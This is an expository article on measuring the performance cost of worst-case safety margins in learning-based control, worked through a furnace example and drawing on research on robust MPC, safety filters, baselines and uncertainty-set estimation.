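# Measuring the Performance Cost of Worst-Case Safety Margins Around Learned Models

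## What a safety margin is and why it costs performance

A safety margin is the distance a controller keeps from a limit so that errors in its predictions do not carry the system across. For example, a chemical plant runs its reactor some degrees below the maximum temperature, and a self-driving car leaves more room beside a parked van than its planned path needs. Keeping this distance reduces performance because the best operating point is often on or near the limit. Engineers can calculate the loss using control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. The calculation is harder when the controller relies on a model learned from data, because the model's errors are difficult to bound in advance.

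Process engineers call the margin back-off. In *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, Jan, Narasimhan and Skogestad describe plants that make the most profit right at a constraint, where some disturbances would push them out of their permitted range. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), practitioners measure how much a variable such as temperature fluctuates in normal operation and set its target a conservative distance from its limit. If better instruments or a better controller reduce the fluctuation, they move the target closer to the limit and use the difference in profit to estimate what the improvement is worth.

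### The parts of a controlled system

A dynamic system is anything whose condition changes over time according to some rule. Its state is the set of variables that is enough to describe it and predict what it will do. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small car on a race track, whose state consists of two numbers for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The controller acts on the state through its inputs, which in this example are the car's acceleration and the change in its turn rate. Anything else that moves the state is a disturbance. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) counts the model's errors as disturbances, along with wind and worn motors. Treating model errors this way makes it possible to calculate a margin, because a wrong prediction, like a gust of wind, leaves the state somewhere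 other than where the controller expected it.

A limit separates permitted states from forbidden ones. Wang and colleagues' car, for example, must stay on the track and below 1.5 metres per second. If it is heading straight for a boundary half a metre away at top speed, it is still in a permitted state, but it can neither brake nor turn in time to stay on the track. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish the permitted states from the safe set, the states from which a controller can avoid violations at all future times. The car would need extra braking distance even with a perfect model. The safety margin is added to that distance to allow for errors.

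Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the true behaviour of a system as a nominal part plus an unknown part. The nominal model is the single best estimate of how the system responds, and in a learning-based controller it usually comes from data. The uncertainty set contains the model errors and disturbances that the design has to withstand. A safety guarantee covers only the errors and disturbances in this set. Hsu and colleagues likewise argue that a guarantee only specifies the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen, in response to the complaint that safety guarantees require an impossible absolute safety.

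Feedback reduces the errors that do occur. The controller measures the state, compares it with the intended one and corrects the difference. Model predictive control (MPC) combines feedback with planning. *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems* (Hewing, 2020) describes a controller that measures the state, uses the model to choose a sequence of inputs that respects the constraints over a short horizon, applies only the first input, then measures and plans again. Basic MPC ignores uncertainty and relies on this constant re-planning. Robust MPC plans with limits moved inward by the safety margin, a step called constraint tightening. Brunke and colleagues say that robust MPC usually performs poorly because a cautious uncertainty set produces tight constraints, and the constraints take precedence over the cost.

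A designer can also let a policy that ignores safety perform the task and add a safety filter. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action when the monitor flags it. The performance cost then comes from the interventions. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports that adding a filter to π0.5, a learned robot policy, lowered its success rate from 88.0% to 83.0% in a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO-10. The share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 points. Whether the filter lowered performance therefore depends on whether an unsafe success counts as a success.

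Too much caution can also prevent a system from completing its task at all. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

### A furnace with a learned model

A furnace with a single number for its state is enough to show where a margin comes from. Let x be its temperature, scaled so that it must stay between 0 and 1. The furnace earns 100 times its target temperature z, so hotter is better. From one step to the next the temperature follows

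x_next = a·x + u + w

where a is the share of its temperature that the furnace retains, u is the heat the controller adds, and w is a disturbance, such as a cold batch of material, of at most 0.05 in either direction. Nobody knows a exactly. A model fitted to past data puts it at 0.9, and the engineer takes it as given, for now, that this estimate is wrong by at most 0.05. The uncertainty set therefore holds every a from 0.85 to 0.95, together with every disturbance from −0.05 to 0.05.

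Without any uncertainty the engineer would set z = 1 and earn 100. How far below that she must go depends on her controller, which is

u = 0.1·z − 0.4·(x − z)

The first term supplies the heat that holds the furnace on target if the nominal model is right, since 0.9z + 0.1z = z. The second term is the feedback. By itself the furnace would carry 0.9 of any deviation into the next step; the feedback takes away 0.4 and leaves half. Write e for the deviation x − z. Putting the controller into the furnace's equation gives

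e_next = 0.5·e + (a − 0.9)·x + w

Each step halves the old deviation and adds two new errors. The model's error, (a − 0.9)·x, is at most 0.05, because x is at most 1. The disturbance adds at most another 0.05. In the worst case both push upward every time, and a furnace that starts on target is 0.1 too hot after one step, then 0.15, then 0.175, then 0.1875. These are the partial sums of a geometric series, whose total is

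(0.05 + 0.05) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

The highest safe target is therefore 0.8, and earnings fall from 100 to 80.

The derivation bounds the model's error by assuming that the temperature stays below 1, which is what the margin is meant to ensure. This assumption is justified because if the deviation is at most 0.2, the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. A furnace that starts between 0.6 and 1 therefore stays in that range. Control theorists call such a range an invariant set, and Hsu and colleagues base their definition of a safe set on this property. The margin cannot be smaller, because with a = 0.95 and a disturbance of 0.05 at every step, the temperature gradually rises towards exactly 1.

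In general, the margin is the sum of the two error bounds divided by one minus the feedback factor. If the controller supplied only the holding heat and let deviations die away on their own, the factor would be 0.9 and the margin would be 0.1/0.1 = 1, the furnace's whole range. Stronger feedback would bring the margin below 0.2, but it needs larger changes in heater power, which is also limited.

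In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) give the same sum for systems with many variables. They assume a linear nominal model whose error always lies in a bounded set W. They draw a tube around the planned path to contain every path the errors allow. The tube's width after i steps is the sum of the terms (A + BK)^j W for j from 0 to i − 1. For the furnace, A + BK is the factor 0.5 and W runs from −0.1 to 0.1.

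### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The margin of 0.2 protects the furnace against every sequence of disturbances in the set, including one that pushes upward forever. This is a worst-case, or robust, guarantee. A probabilistic guarantee is weaker because it allows violations with up to a stated probability. Hewing treats the hard limit as the special case where that probability is zero. According to the review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), allowing a small, explicit chance of violation can reduce conservatism, meaning margin beyond what the true system would need, provided that a probabilistic description of the uncertainty is available.

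Suppose the furnace's disturbances are independent from step to step and equally likely to take any value between −0.05 and 0.05. A deviation near the worst case then occurs only after several large upward disturbances in a row. The worst-case rule adds 0.1 to the margin for these disturbances, but the deviation they cause exceeds 0.08 in fewer than one step in 200. An engineer who tolerates that rate can raise the target by about 0.02 and earn about 2 more.

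The half of the margin that covers model error does not shrink this way. If a is really 0.95, it is 0.95 at every step, so the errors add up in one direction instead of cancelling. Hewing's formulation uses separate terms for parameters that are uncertain but constant and for noise that varies over time. To apply probability to a, the engineer has to know how likely each value of a is, which she cannot learn from the furnace's daily fluctuations.

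Worst-case design sometimes yields no plan at all. Gaussian noise has no upper bound, and *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) lists this among the cases where robust control is difficult to apply. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (2025), robust MPC found no feasible plan in any test environment, while the probabilistic controller satisfied the constraints with more than the required 95% probability.

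Hsu and colleagues restrict probabilistic guarantees to settings with high uncertainty and limited stakes, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that may occasionally bump into something. These guarantees do not suit a self-driving car, because they allow a catastrophe even when every modelling assumption is true. Statistical assessments can also miss dangerous events, many of which are rare because they are extreme, a problem that self-driving engineers call the long tail. Besides the stakes, the choice depends on what is known about the errors, because a probabilistic design needs their distribution, which takes much more knowledge than the bound a worst-case design needs.

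### Why learned models make the choice hard

A learned model comes with neither. It may output a confidence estimate, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that simulate an environment, warns that these estimates may not match the model's actual errors, especially in situations the data represent poorly. Small errors also grow because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, and the predicted path can drift away from anything in the training data.

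The errors also vary in size. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a simulated car moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it did in training, and the prediction error rises sharply when the car enters the zone. A single error bound large enough for the slippery zone would be far too large everywhere else.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) compared three controllers that used a learned model to steer a simulated car past a round obstacle. One used MPC without a margin, one used MPC with a fixed error bound, and one used MPC with an error bound that varies with the car's state and widens away from the training data. Inside the training region, all three controllers reached the goal in all ten runs. The two with margins passed about five centimetres further from the obstacle, but the extra distance brought no benefit in those runs.

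The researchers then made the car cross a region without training data, where they had also altered its steering and acceleration. The average one-step prediction error was about seven times as large. Plain MPC failed in two of ten runs, the fixed bound in one, and the varying bound in none. These results show that one fixed margin can be unnecessary in one place and too small in another, though ten runs with altered dynamics cannot establish a failure rate.

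Model error usually comes from scarce data. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) observe that learned models are typically unreliable outside their training data. They train several models together and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. Their safety filter avoids the regions where the models disagree, and it loosens as new data shrink those regions. They add that the resulting safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever it is treated as certain.

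That condition can fail even where data are plentiful. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) examines a model trained on collision-free drives around an obstacle. The drives densely cover the space near the obstacle, but the steering there varies little, so the model has few examples of what a different steering command would do. It may therefore predict that steering has little effect near the obstacle, where steering matters most. Judged by the number of nearby data points, the region would seem well understood.

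The furnace may have a similar weakness. Careful operators seldom run it near 1, so their logs contain few readings from that range. The bound of 0.05 therefore has the least evidence to support it at the most profitable temperatures.

### What to ask about a margin

With the furnace's target at 0.8, the safety margin lowers performance by 20 compared with a furnace whose target is at the limit. But a furnace subject to disturbances can't safely have its target there, so a fair figure needs a different baseline.

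Some of this performance loss may be avoidable. If a is actually 0.9, a target of 0.9 is safe with the same feedback, so better knowledge of a would recover 10 of the 20.

The uncertainty set may also be wrong. If a is 0.97, a steady disturbance of 0.05 will drive the temperature to about 1.05, even with the target still at 0.8. Until then, the furnace earns the same 80.

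## Choosing what to compare against

The performance lost to a safety margin is defined only relative to a baseline. The furnace loses 20 against a target of 1, 15 against the best safe controller the engineer could build if she knew a exactly, and 10 against the best safe controller she could build knowing only that a lies between 0.85 and 0.95. Its own score is 80 in each case.

### Four values and three gaps

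Four values are enough to separate the causes of a loss:

- The unconstrained optimum is what the best policy achieves when it may cross any limit.
- The informed optimum is what the best policy achieves when it must never cross a limit and its designer knows the true system.
- The robust optimum is what the best policy achieves when it must respect the limits on every system in the uncertainty set.
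- The deployed value is what the policy in use achieves.

The performance loss from the constraint is the drop from the unconstrained optimum to the informed optimum. The loss from uncertainty is the further drop to the robust optimum. The loss from approximation is the remaining drop to the deployed value, which occurs because the best robust policy is usually too hard to compute, so designers use a simpler one.

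If the uncertainty set contains the true system and the deployed policy is safe for the whole set, none of these costs can be negative, because each definition allows a subset of the policies the previous one allows. A value above the robust optimum is therefore a warning that the deployed policy is not safe for the whole set.

Brunke and colleagues treat the informed optimum as the goal of safe learning, which a learned policy can only approximate. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, measure how far a controller that learns about the system while running it falls short of that optimum. The controller's regret is its total cost minus the expected total cost of the best safe controller in a chosen class, designed with the true dynamics. Regret therefore combines the losses from uncertainty and approximation.

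*Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Shi and De Schutter, 2024) uses a ratio instead. It divides the cost of an MPC controller that treats its nominal model as exact by the cost of an oracle controller that has the true model, and bounds this ratio for the worst model error in the set. The system has input constraints but no state constraints, so the ratio measures how much a wrong model degrades performance when there is no safety margin. *Regret and Conservatism of Distributionally Robust Constrained Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of uncertainty on cost. It compares one controller with and without the true disturbance distribution, and attributes the difference in cost to the change in constraint tightening.

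A baseline can also be too weak. Earlier studies compared learning controllers with the best safe linear controller, which multiplies the deviation by a fixed number K. K must be chosen both to keep costs low and to prevent violations. A linear controller also reacts equally strongly in both directions, even when one limit is close and the other far away. Schiffer and Janson point out that the best safe linear controller can be far worse than the best safe controller of any kind, so a learning controller with small regret against the linear one may still perform much worse than is possible. Their 2025 sequel of the same title uses a stronger baseline, linear controllers with a correction that takes over whenever the linear rule would break the constraint.

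### Splitting the furnace's loss

The furnace has no unconstrained optimum, since a hotter target always earns more. Its limit of 1, worth 100, serves as the reference instead.

If the controller corrected the whole deviation at every step, the feedback factor would be 0. An engineer who knows a would then face only the disturbance of at most 0.05, so the margin would be 0.05 / (1 − 0) = 0.05 and the furnace would earn 95. If she knows only the range of a, the model error adds another 0.05, which raises the margin to 0.1 and lowers earnings to 90. The controller in use removes only half of each deviation, which doubles the margin to 0.2 and lowers earnings to 80.

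| Gap | Furnace | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the constraint | 100 − 95 = 5 | Neither data about a nor better control, only smaller or more predictable disturbances |
| Cost of uncertainty | 95 − 90 = 5 | Data that narrow the range of a |
| Cost of approximation | 90 − 80 = 10 | Better design, here faster feedback |

The figure of 90 is for a controller with a fixed target. A controller that estimated *a* from its own temperature readings could raise its target as the range narrowed, and would eventually earn more.

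The split also depends on which cause the engineer removes first. If she learns the exact value of a while the feedback is still slow, she gains 10, and speeding up the feedback then gains only 5 more. If she speeds up the feedback first, she gains 10 from that and 5 from learning a. Slow feedback doubles the effect of every error, including the model's, so part of the loss has two causes and fixing either one recovers it. An engineer choosing between more data and a better controller should therefore calculate how much each would improve her current system.

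Schiffer and Janson show how quickly data can reduce the performance lost to uncertainty. They study a system with one state and one input, and assume the noise is large enough to occasionally carry the state across the whole permitted range. Total regret after T steps then grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per step shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many steps reduce it to about a tenth.

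*Safe Control with Minimal Regret* (Martin, Furieri and colleagues, 2022) uses a more demanding baseline, a clairvoyant controller that knows every disturbance in advance. Such a controller could hold the furnace at exactly 1 and earn 100. This comparison makes the 5 lost to disturbances look like a fault of the controller being evaluated, although no controller without foresight could avoid that loss.

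### What to measure

The furnace has a price for every degree. Most systems do not, and researchers report performance in several units.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop cost or return | Total cost or reward while the controller runs the system | Rare bad runs, if only the average appears; the effect of the weights in the cost function |
| Share of starting states with a safe plan | How many situations the controller can handle | How well it performs in them |
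| Time to finish a task | Delay caused by caution | Runs that never finish |
| Throughput | Output per hour | What each unit of output costs |
| Frequency of intervention | How often a safety filter overrides the policy | What each override costs, and any caution within the policy itself |

An average can hide poor performance from some starting states. *BP-MPC* (2023) tunes an MPC controller, runs it from 1,000 slightly different starting states and divides each run's cost by the best achievable cost. The controller did well from about 90% of the states and much worse from the other 10%. Combining objectives into a single total is a separate problem, because someone has to choose weights that set how much one objective is worth in terms of another. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reporting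 a separate loss for each objective.

The share of starting states from which a planner finds a safe plan can be measured without a cost function. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (Dokania and Nakka, 2026) used this share to compare two planners for a simulated vehicle near a round obstacle. Both planners used the same barrier function, a formula that marks a set of states as safe. It required the vehicle to keep its full braking distance from the obstacle, even when driving past or away from it. One planner had to keep every step of its plan inside the marked set, while the other only had to end its plan there and avoid the obstacle on the way. At 1.5 metres per second, the stricter planner found a safe plan from 44% of 10,000 positions and the other from 80%. At 1 metre per second and with a different heading, the shares were 72% and 84%.

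Both planners had an exact model and no disturbances, so the whole difference comes from approximation, and more data could not have reduced it. The percentages depend on where the researchers drew the boundary of the test area. The obstacle covers about 13% of their square, so the highest possible score was about 87%. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (2023) avoids this problem by counting only the starting states from which a robust policy exists. Similarly, *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems* (2024) reports each method's share of the largest set that any robust design could keep safe. A score of 100% then means that approximation loses none of these states.

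Two controllers with the same score can still differ by a large amount of money. The furnace stays below its limit from any starting temperature between 0 and 1, whether the engineer uses the slow controller with a target of 0.8 or the fast one with a target of 0.9. Both score 100%, but one earns 10 more. Dokania and Nakka therefore also ran a driving task that followed a loop ten centimetres from the obstacle. The stricter planner either stayed far from the path or moved too slowly to keep up.

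Completion time would capture the slow driving, but it is undefined for a vehicle that never completes the loop. If researchers average only the completed runs, a controller that doesn't finish the hard ones looks faster than it is. That average would exclude the prototype cars that took the off-ramp instead of merging.

A safety margin can worsen either throughput or cost per unit without affecting the other. Schwientek and colleagues measured the operating cost per tonne of product for a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. That figure doesn't depend on how much material passes through the column, so it would not reveal a margin that kept the column at 60% of its normal load.

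The frequency of intervention is easy to log, but it is the least direct of the five measures. An override may be anything from a slight steering correction to an emergency stop. Brunke and colleagues note that designers usually build the filter and the controller separately, and that the controller may then keep trying to cross the limit, which produces poor behaviour. A high count may reflect only this conflict. A policy trained together with its filter may rarely trigger it and still keep a wide margin of its own.

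### The world in which performance is scored

All four values are defined using each policy's performance on the true system, which the designer does not have. She can instead use the nominal model, an average over the possible systems and disturbances, or the worst case among them. This choice can change which design looks better.

An engineer who trusts the estimate a = 0.9 and corrects every deviation fully would set the target at 0.95. On the nominal model, this design beats the cautious target of 0.9 by 5 and never crosses the limit. If a is actually 0.95, the temperature averages exactly 1, which is the limit, and the furnace spends about half its time above it when disturbances are equally likely in both directions. A worst-case score that counts violations ranks the cautious design first.

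Schwientek and colleagues define the price of robustness as the performance a robust design gives up in the nominal scenario, where everything turns out as expected. For their column, engineers fix five features at construction, such as the diameter and the number of stages, and can adjust two settings later. The researchers created 28 scenarios by varying the load, the feed and the thermodynamic behaviour. On a common scale, operating costs were between 0.90 and 1.00 for columns designed only for the nominal scenario, and between 0.95 and 1.05 for robust columns in their worst scenario. With the settings adjusted to the nominal scenario, the same robust columns cost between 0.90 and 0.98.

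These ranges cover columns with different construction budgets. At the same budget, the price of robustness was zero for expensive columns and positive for cheaper ones. If the two settings also had to stay fixed in every scenario, the worst-case operating cost rose to between 1.25 and 1.46. Most of that increase comes from an approximation in the design method, which ignores the operators' ability to respond.

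Martin and colleagues found that rankings reverse depending on the disturbance, even among controllers designed for the same limits. They compared a controller that minimises average cost, one that minimises worst-case cost and one that minimises the largest loss relative to the clairvoyant controller. Under Gaussian noise, the average-cost controller had the lowest cost, and the worst-case controller's cost was 21% higher. Under the worst disturbance, the worst-case controller had the lowest cost, and the average-cost controller's was 18% higher. When the disturbances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the third controller had the lowest cost. The average-cost controller's was 41% higher, and the worst-case controller's was more than twice as high.

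These differences are only in cost. The controllers guarantee the limits only for disturbances between −1 and 1, and Gaussian noise of the strength used here falls outside that range about a third of the time. *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (2021) describes the same tendency more generally: average-cost and worst-case controllers do well in the environment they were designed for and can do badly in others.

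A baseline also depends on which disturbances and which plant it assumes. Martin and colleagues show that, without constraints, one clairvoyant policy is best for every disturbance. With safety constraints there may be no such policy, in which case the researcher has to choose between the policy that is best on average and the one that is best in the worst case. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) takes a controller designed on an approximate model and compares its cost on the real plant with both the optimal cost for the model and the optimal cost for the plant.

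Scoring by average performance can make uncertainty seem to matter very little. Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, prove that in smooth problems without constraints, a planner that ignores small uncertainties has an expected cost only slightly above the optimum. Their example shows that this can fail when the state has limits, the case that matters for a safety margin.

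### Unsafe baselines and unequal violation rates

If the baseline breaks the limits, part of its advantage comes from breaking them. Schwientek and colleagues took five columns designed for the nominal scenario and looked for workable settings in each of the 28 scenarios. For each column, they found none in 7 to 15 scenarios. The cheapest robust column costs about 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal one, but the nominal designs often could not meet their purity or capacity requirements.

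*Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) calls this kind of comparison pessimistic. Nominal conditions may not occur, and the robust solution may then perform better than the nominal one.

Two designs that both count as safe may provide different levels of safety. One may have a worst-case guarantee, while the other has a probabilistic guarantee or only a penalty that encourages the controller to respect the limit, which Brunke and colleagues rank as the weakest level. A controller with a weaker level of safety has more freedom and should perform better, even if its design is no better.

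For the furnace, accepting a violation in at most one step in 200 raised earnings by about 2 per step. Over 200 steps, the gain is about 400, which equals five steps' earnings at the original target. The higher target is worthwhile if a violation costs less than 400, but a damaged furnace would cost far more. A fair comparison either holds the violation rate equal for both designs or assigns a cost to each violation.

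Schiffer and Janson accept a small mismatch of this kind, which they call slightly unfair. Their learning controller is allowed to violate the constraint with a very small probability, while the baseline must never violate it. The learning controller needs this allowance because nothing learned from noisy data is certain. They argue that giving the baseline the same allowance would hardly change its cost. That argument depends on the probability being tiny. At one violation in 200 steps, the allowance is already worth 2 of the furnace's 20.

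## Estimating the uncertainty set from assumptions about the system

The furnace's engineer has so far assumed that a lies between 0.85 and 0.95. To derive such a range from data, she has to assume something about the disturbance, such as a maximum size or a probability distribution, because a large enough disturbance could reconcile any reading with any value of a. If the unknown part of the system is a curve instead of a single number, she also has to assume something about how smooth the curve is. When the assumptions are true, the uncertainty set contains the true system, either always or with a stated probability called the set's coverage.

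### Keeping every model that fits the data

Set-membership estimation starts from a bound on the disturbance and keeps every model that could have produced the data within that bound. At each step the engineer knows the temperature x, the heat u she added and the next temperature x_next, so she can compute x_next − u, which equals a·x + w. For any candidate value of a, she subtracts a·x to find the disturbance w that must have occurred if that candidate is correct. If w is larger than the bound of 0.05, she discards the candidate.

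Suppose she takes two readings at x = 0.8 and finds that x_next − u is 0.74 the first time and 0.70 the second. The first reading puts 0.8a between 0.69 and 0.79, so a lies between 0.8625 and 0.9875. The second puts 0.8a between 0.65 and 0.75, so a lies between 0.8125 and 0.9375. Only the values from 0.8625 to 0.9375 pass both tests. The largest possible model error falls from 0.05 to 0.0375, and the margin falls from 0.2 to

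(0.0375 + 0.05) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.175

She can raise the target to 0.825 and earn 2.5 more. A reading of 0.72 would not have let her raise it, since every value in the original range is consistent with that reading. Readings narrow the range only when the disturbance is far enough from zero, and hot readings narrow it more than cool ones. A single reading limits a to a range 0.125 wide at x = 0.8 and 0.25 wide at x = 0.4.

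The method works the same way for systems with many variables, where each reading rules out some of the candidate matrices. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu et al., 2023) proves how fast the set shrinks when the disturbances are independent, the inputs vary enough and the noise bound is exact. For uniformly distributed disturbances and others that come close to their bound often enough, the set's diameter after T readings is proportional to 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors. If the furnace's disturbances are uniform, the remaining range is on average about 0.0025 wide after 100 readings at x = 0.8 and about 0.0006 wide after 400.

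Independence matters only for this speed. The set contains the true system as long as every disturbance respects the bound, even if the disturbances follow a pattern or an adversary chooses them.

### When the noise bound is wrong

Engineers rarely know the noise bound exactly. If the furnace's engineer assumes 0.07 when the true bound is 0.05, her two readings rule out none of the original range, and her margin is (0.05 + 0.07) / 0.5 = 0.24. More readings at x = 0.8 could narrow the range of a, but never to a width below 0.05. Li and colleagues prove more generally that with a loose bound, the set shrinks towards a region whose size is proportional to how far the assumed bound exceeds the true one.

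A bound that is too small is more dangerous. Suppose a is really 0.93 and the engineer assumes that disturbances never exceed 0.03 in size. The disturbance in the second reading was −0.044, so she rules out the true value of a. The range she keeps, from 0.8875 to 0.9125, looks like the result of a very informative experiment. She calculates a margin of 0.085 and sets the target at 0.915. A steady disturbance of 0.05 will then drive the temperature to about 1.08.

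If she assumes an even smaller bound, 0.01, she can see the mistake. The first reading requires a to be at least 0.9125 and the second requires it to be at most 0.8875, so no value of a satisfies both and the set is empty. *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* (2020) recommends checking for an empty set, on new data or while the system runs, to detect bounds that are too small. It adds that users will never know whether their bounds are too large. With few data, the check can also miss bounds that are too small. Any assumed bound of 0.02 or more passes it on the furnace's two readings, although the true bound is 0.05.

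That threshold of 0.02, the smallest bound that leaves at least one model, is an estimate of the noise bound. Li and colleagues show that this estimate never exceeds the true bound but approaches it as data accumulate. Using the estimate directly could therefore exclude the true system, so they add an allowance that keeps the true system in the set with a chosen probability and shrinks with more data. The size of the allowance depends on how often disturbances come near their extremes, which the engineer still has to assume. In a simulation of a Boeing 747's flight dynamics, the sets based on the true bound and on the learned one were both smaller than 90% confidence regions from least squares, the standard statistical alternative.

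None of these methods works for unbounded noise such as Gaussian noise. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the sample covariance of the noise, a measure of its overall spread. The resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability, and the method applies to many nonlinear systems.

### Confidence regions from least squares

Least squares chooses the model with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. The furnace's two readings average 0.72, so the estimate is 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9. Its error is the average disturbance divided by 0.8, and this average tends towards zero as positive and negative disturbances cancel. A confidence region is a range around the estimate that contains the true value with a chosen probability.

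The width of the least-squares interval shrinks as 1/√T, so four times as many readings only halve it. The set-membership range shrinks faster. With uniform disturbances and 100 readings at x = 0.8, a conventional 95% interval for a is about 0.014 wide, more than five times the width of the set-membership range. But least squares does not require a maximum disturbance, so it also suits noise with occasional very large values.

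Conventional intervals are approximations that become accurate as the amount of data grows. A safety guarantee needs a region that is valid after a known, finite number of readings. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, build a controller on such a region. Earlier adaptive controllers of this type usually assume from the start that the true system lies in some known set. Lei and colleagues first collect data while adding small random changes to the input, then fit a linear model with a penalty on large parameters. After k readings, the radius of their region has the form

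radius = (√γ · ‖θ*‖ + σ · √(logarithmic terms)) / √(c·(k − 1) + γ)

Here γ is the weight of the penalty, σ measures the strength of the noise and c measures how thoroughly the inputs explore the system. The first term is the error caused by the penalty, which pulls every estimate towards zero, and the second is the error caused by noise. Both shrink roughly as 1/√k, but the formula is valid only after a minimum number of readings.

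The random changes to the input are necessary because data from a well-controlled system contain little information about its dynamics. Suppose the engineer is also unsure how strongly her heater acts, so that the furnace follows a·x + b·u + w. If the temperature stays at 0.8 with a constant input of 0.08, a model with a = 0.9 and b = 1 predicts the same temperature as one with a = 0.95 and b = 0.5, and she cannot distinguish them by taking more readings at that setting. Random changes to the input make the two models' predictions differ, but they also reduce performance, since the planner has to reserve part of the input's permitted range for them.

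Lei and colleagues intersect each new region with the previous one, so the uncertainty set never grows. They prove that if the controller finds a plan at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true system stays in the set, and at every later step the controller finds a plan and the system respects its limits. Here δ is the chance that the set misses the true system and the whole run lacks its guarantee, not a tolerated rate of violations.

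The proof assumes independent disturbances with a known maximum and a known minimum variance. The formula also contains ‖θ*‖, the size of the true parameters. The engineer is still trying to estimate these parameters, so she must supply an upper limit on their size to compute the radius. This is usually easy for a linear system, because she often knows roughly how large its coefficients can be. The corresponding requirement for curves is much harder to meet.

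### Error bands around a learned curve

A real furnace may lose heat faster when it is hot, in which case no single value of a is right. Gaussian-process regression learns a whole curve f from noisy readings. It starts with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that specifies how similar the curve's values at x and x′ are likely to be. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the similarity fades. The method then gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every point:

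μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector y holds the readings, K holds the similarities between the measured points, k(x) holds the similarities between x and those points, and λ is the assumed noise variance. With no data, σ is 1 everywhere. A single reading with λ = 0.01 reduces σ to 0.10 at the measured point, but two length scales away it is still 0.99. The second formula does not include y, so as long as the kernel stays the same, σ depends only on where the engineer measured, and surprising readings do not increase it.

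To turn σ into an error bound, the engineer multiplies it by a factor β chosen so that the true curve stays between μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x), for every x and at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a formula that follows from a 2013 thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

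R limits the strength of the noise, including how often it takes extreme values. The determinant grows with the number of readings, fastest when they are far apart. The tolerated failure probability δ has little effect, because reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises 2 ln(1/δ) only from 9.2 to 13.8.

B is an upper bound on the norm of f, which measures how large and how wiggly the curve is relative to the kernel. With the kernel above, a curve that swings from +1 to −1 over three length scales has a norm of at least 1.4. If it makes the same swing within half a length scale, its norm is at least 4.1. The user has to supply B, because a finite set of exact readings gives only a lower limit on the norm, and the curve might swing sharply between two measured points.

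Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that would let an engineer calculate an upper bound from realistic knowledge of a system. The formula for β therefore contains a number that practitioners do not have. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) write in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* that practitioners typically choose β by rule of thumb, but they defend a careful choice as very useful in practice, since the band still widens away from the data.

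Newer formulas improve other parts of the band. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a band that holds with certainty if the noise has a known maximum. The 2026 experiments in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* compared three bounds in a simulated control task, and the controller that used Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) reduces computation but still requires B.

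Other researchers try to estimate the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates it with statistical guarantees and applies the method to tuning a controller on a real inverted pendulum. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates it from how quickly the approximation error falls as samples are added.

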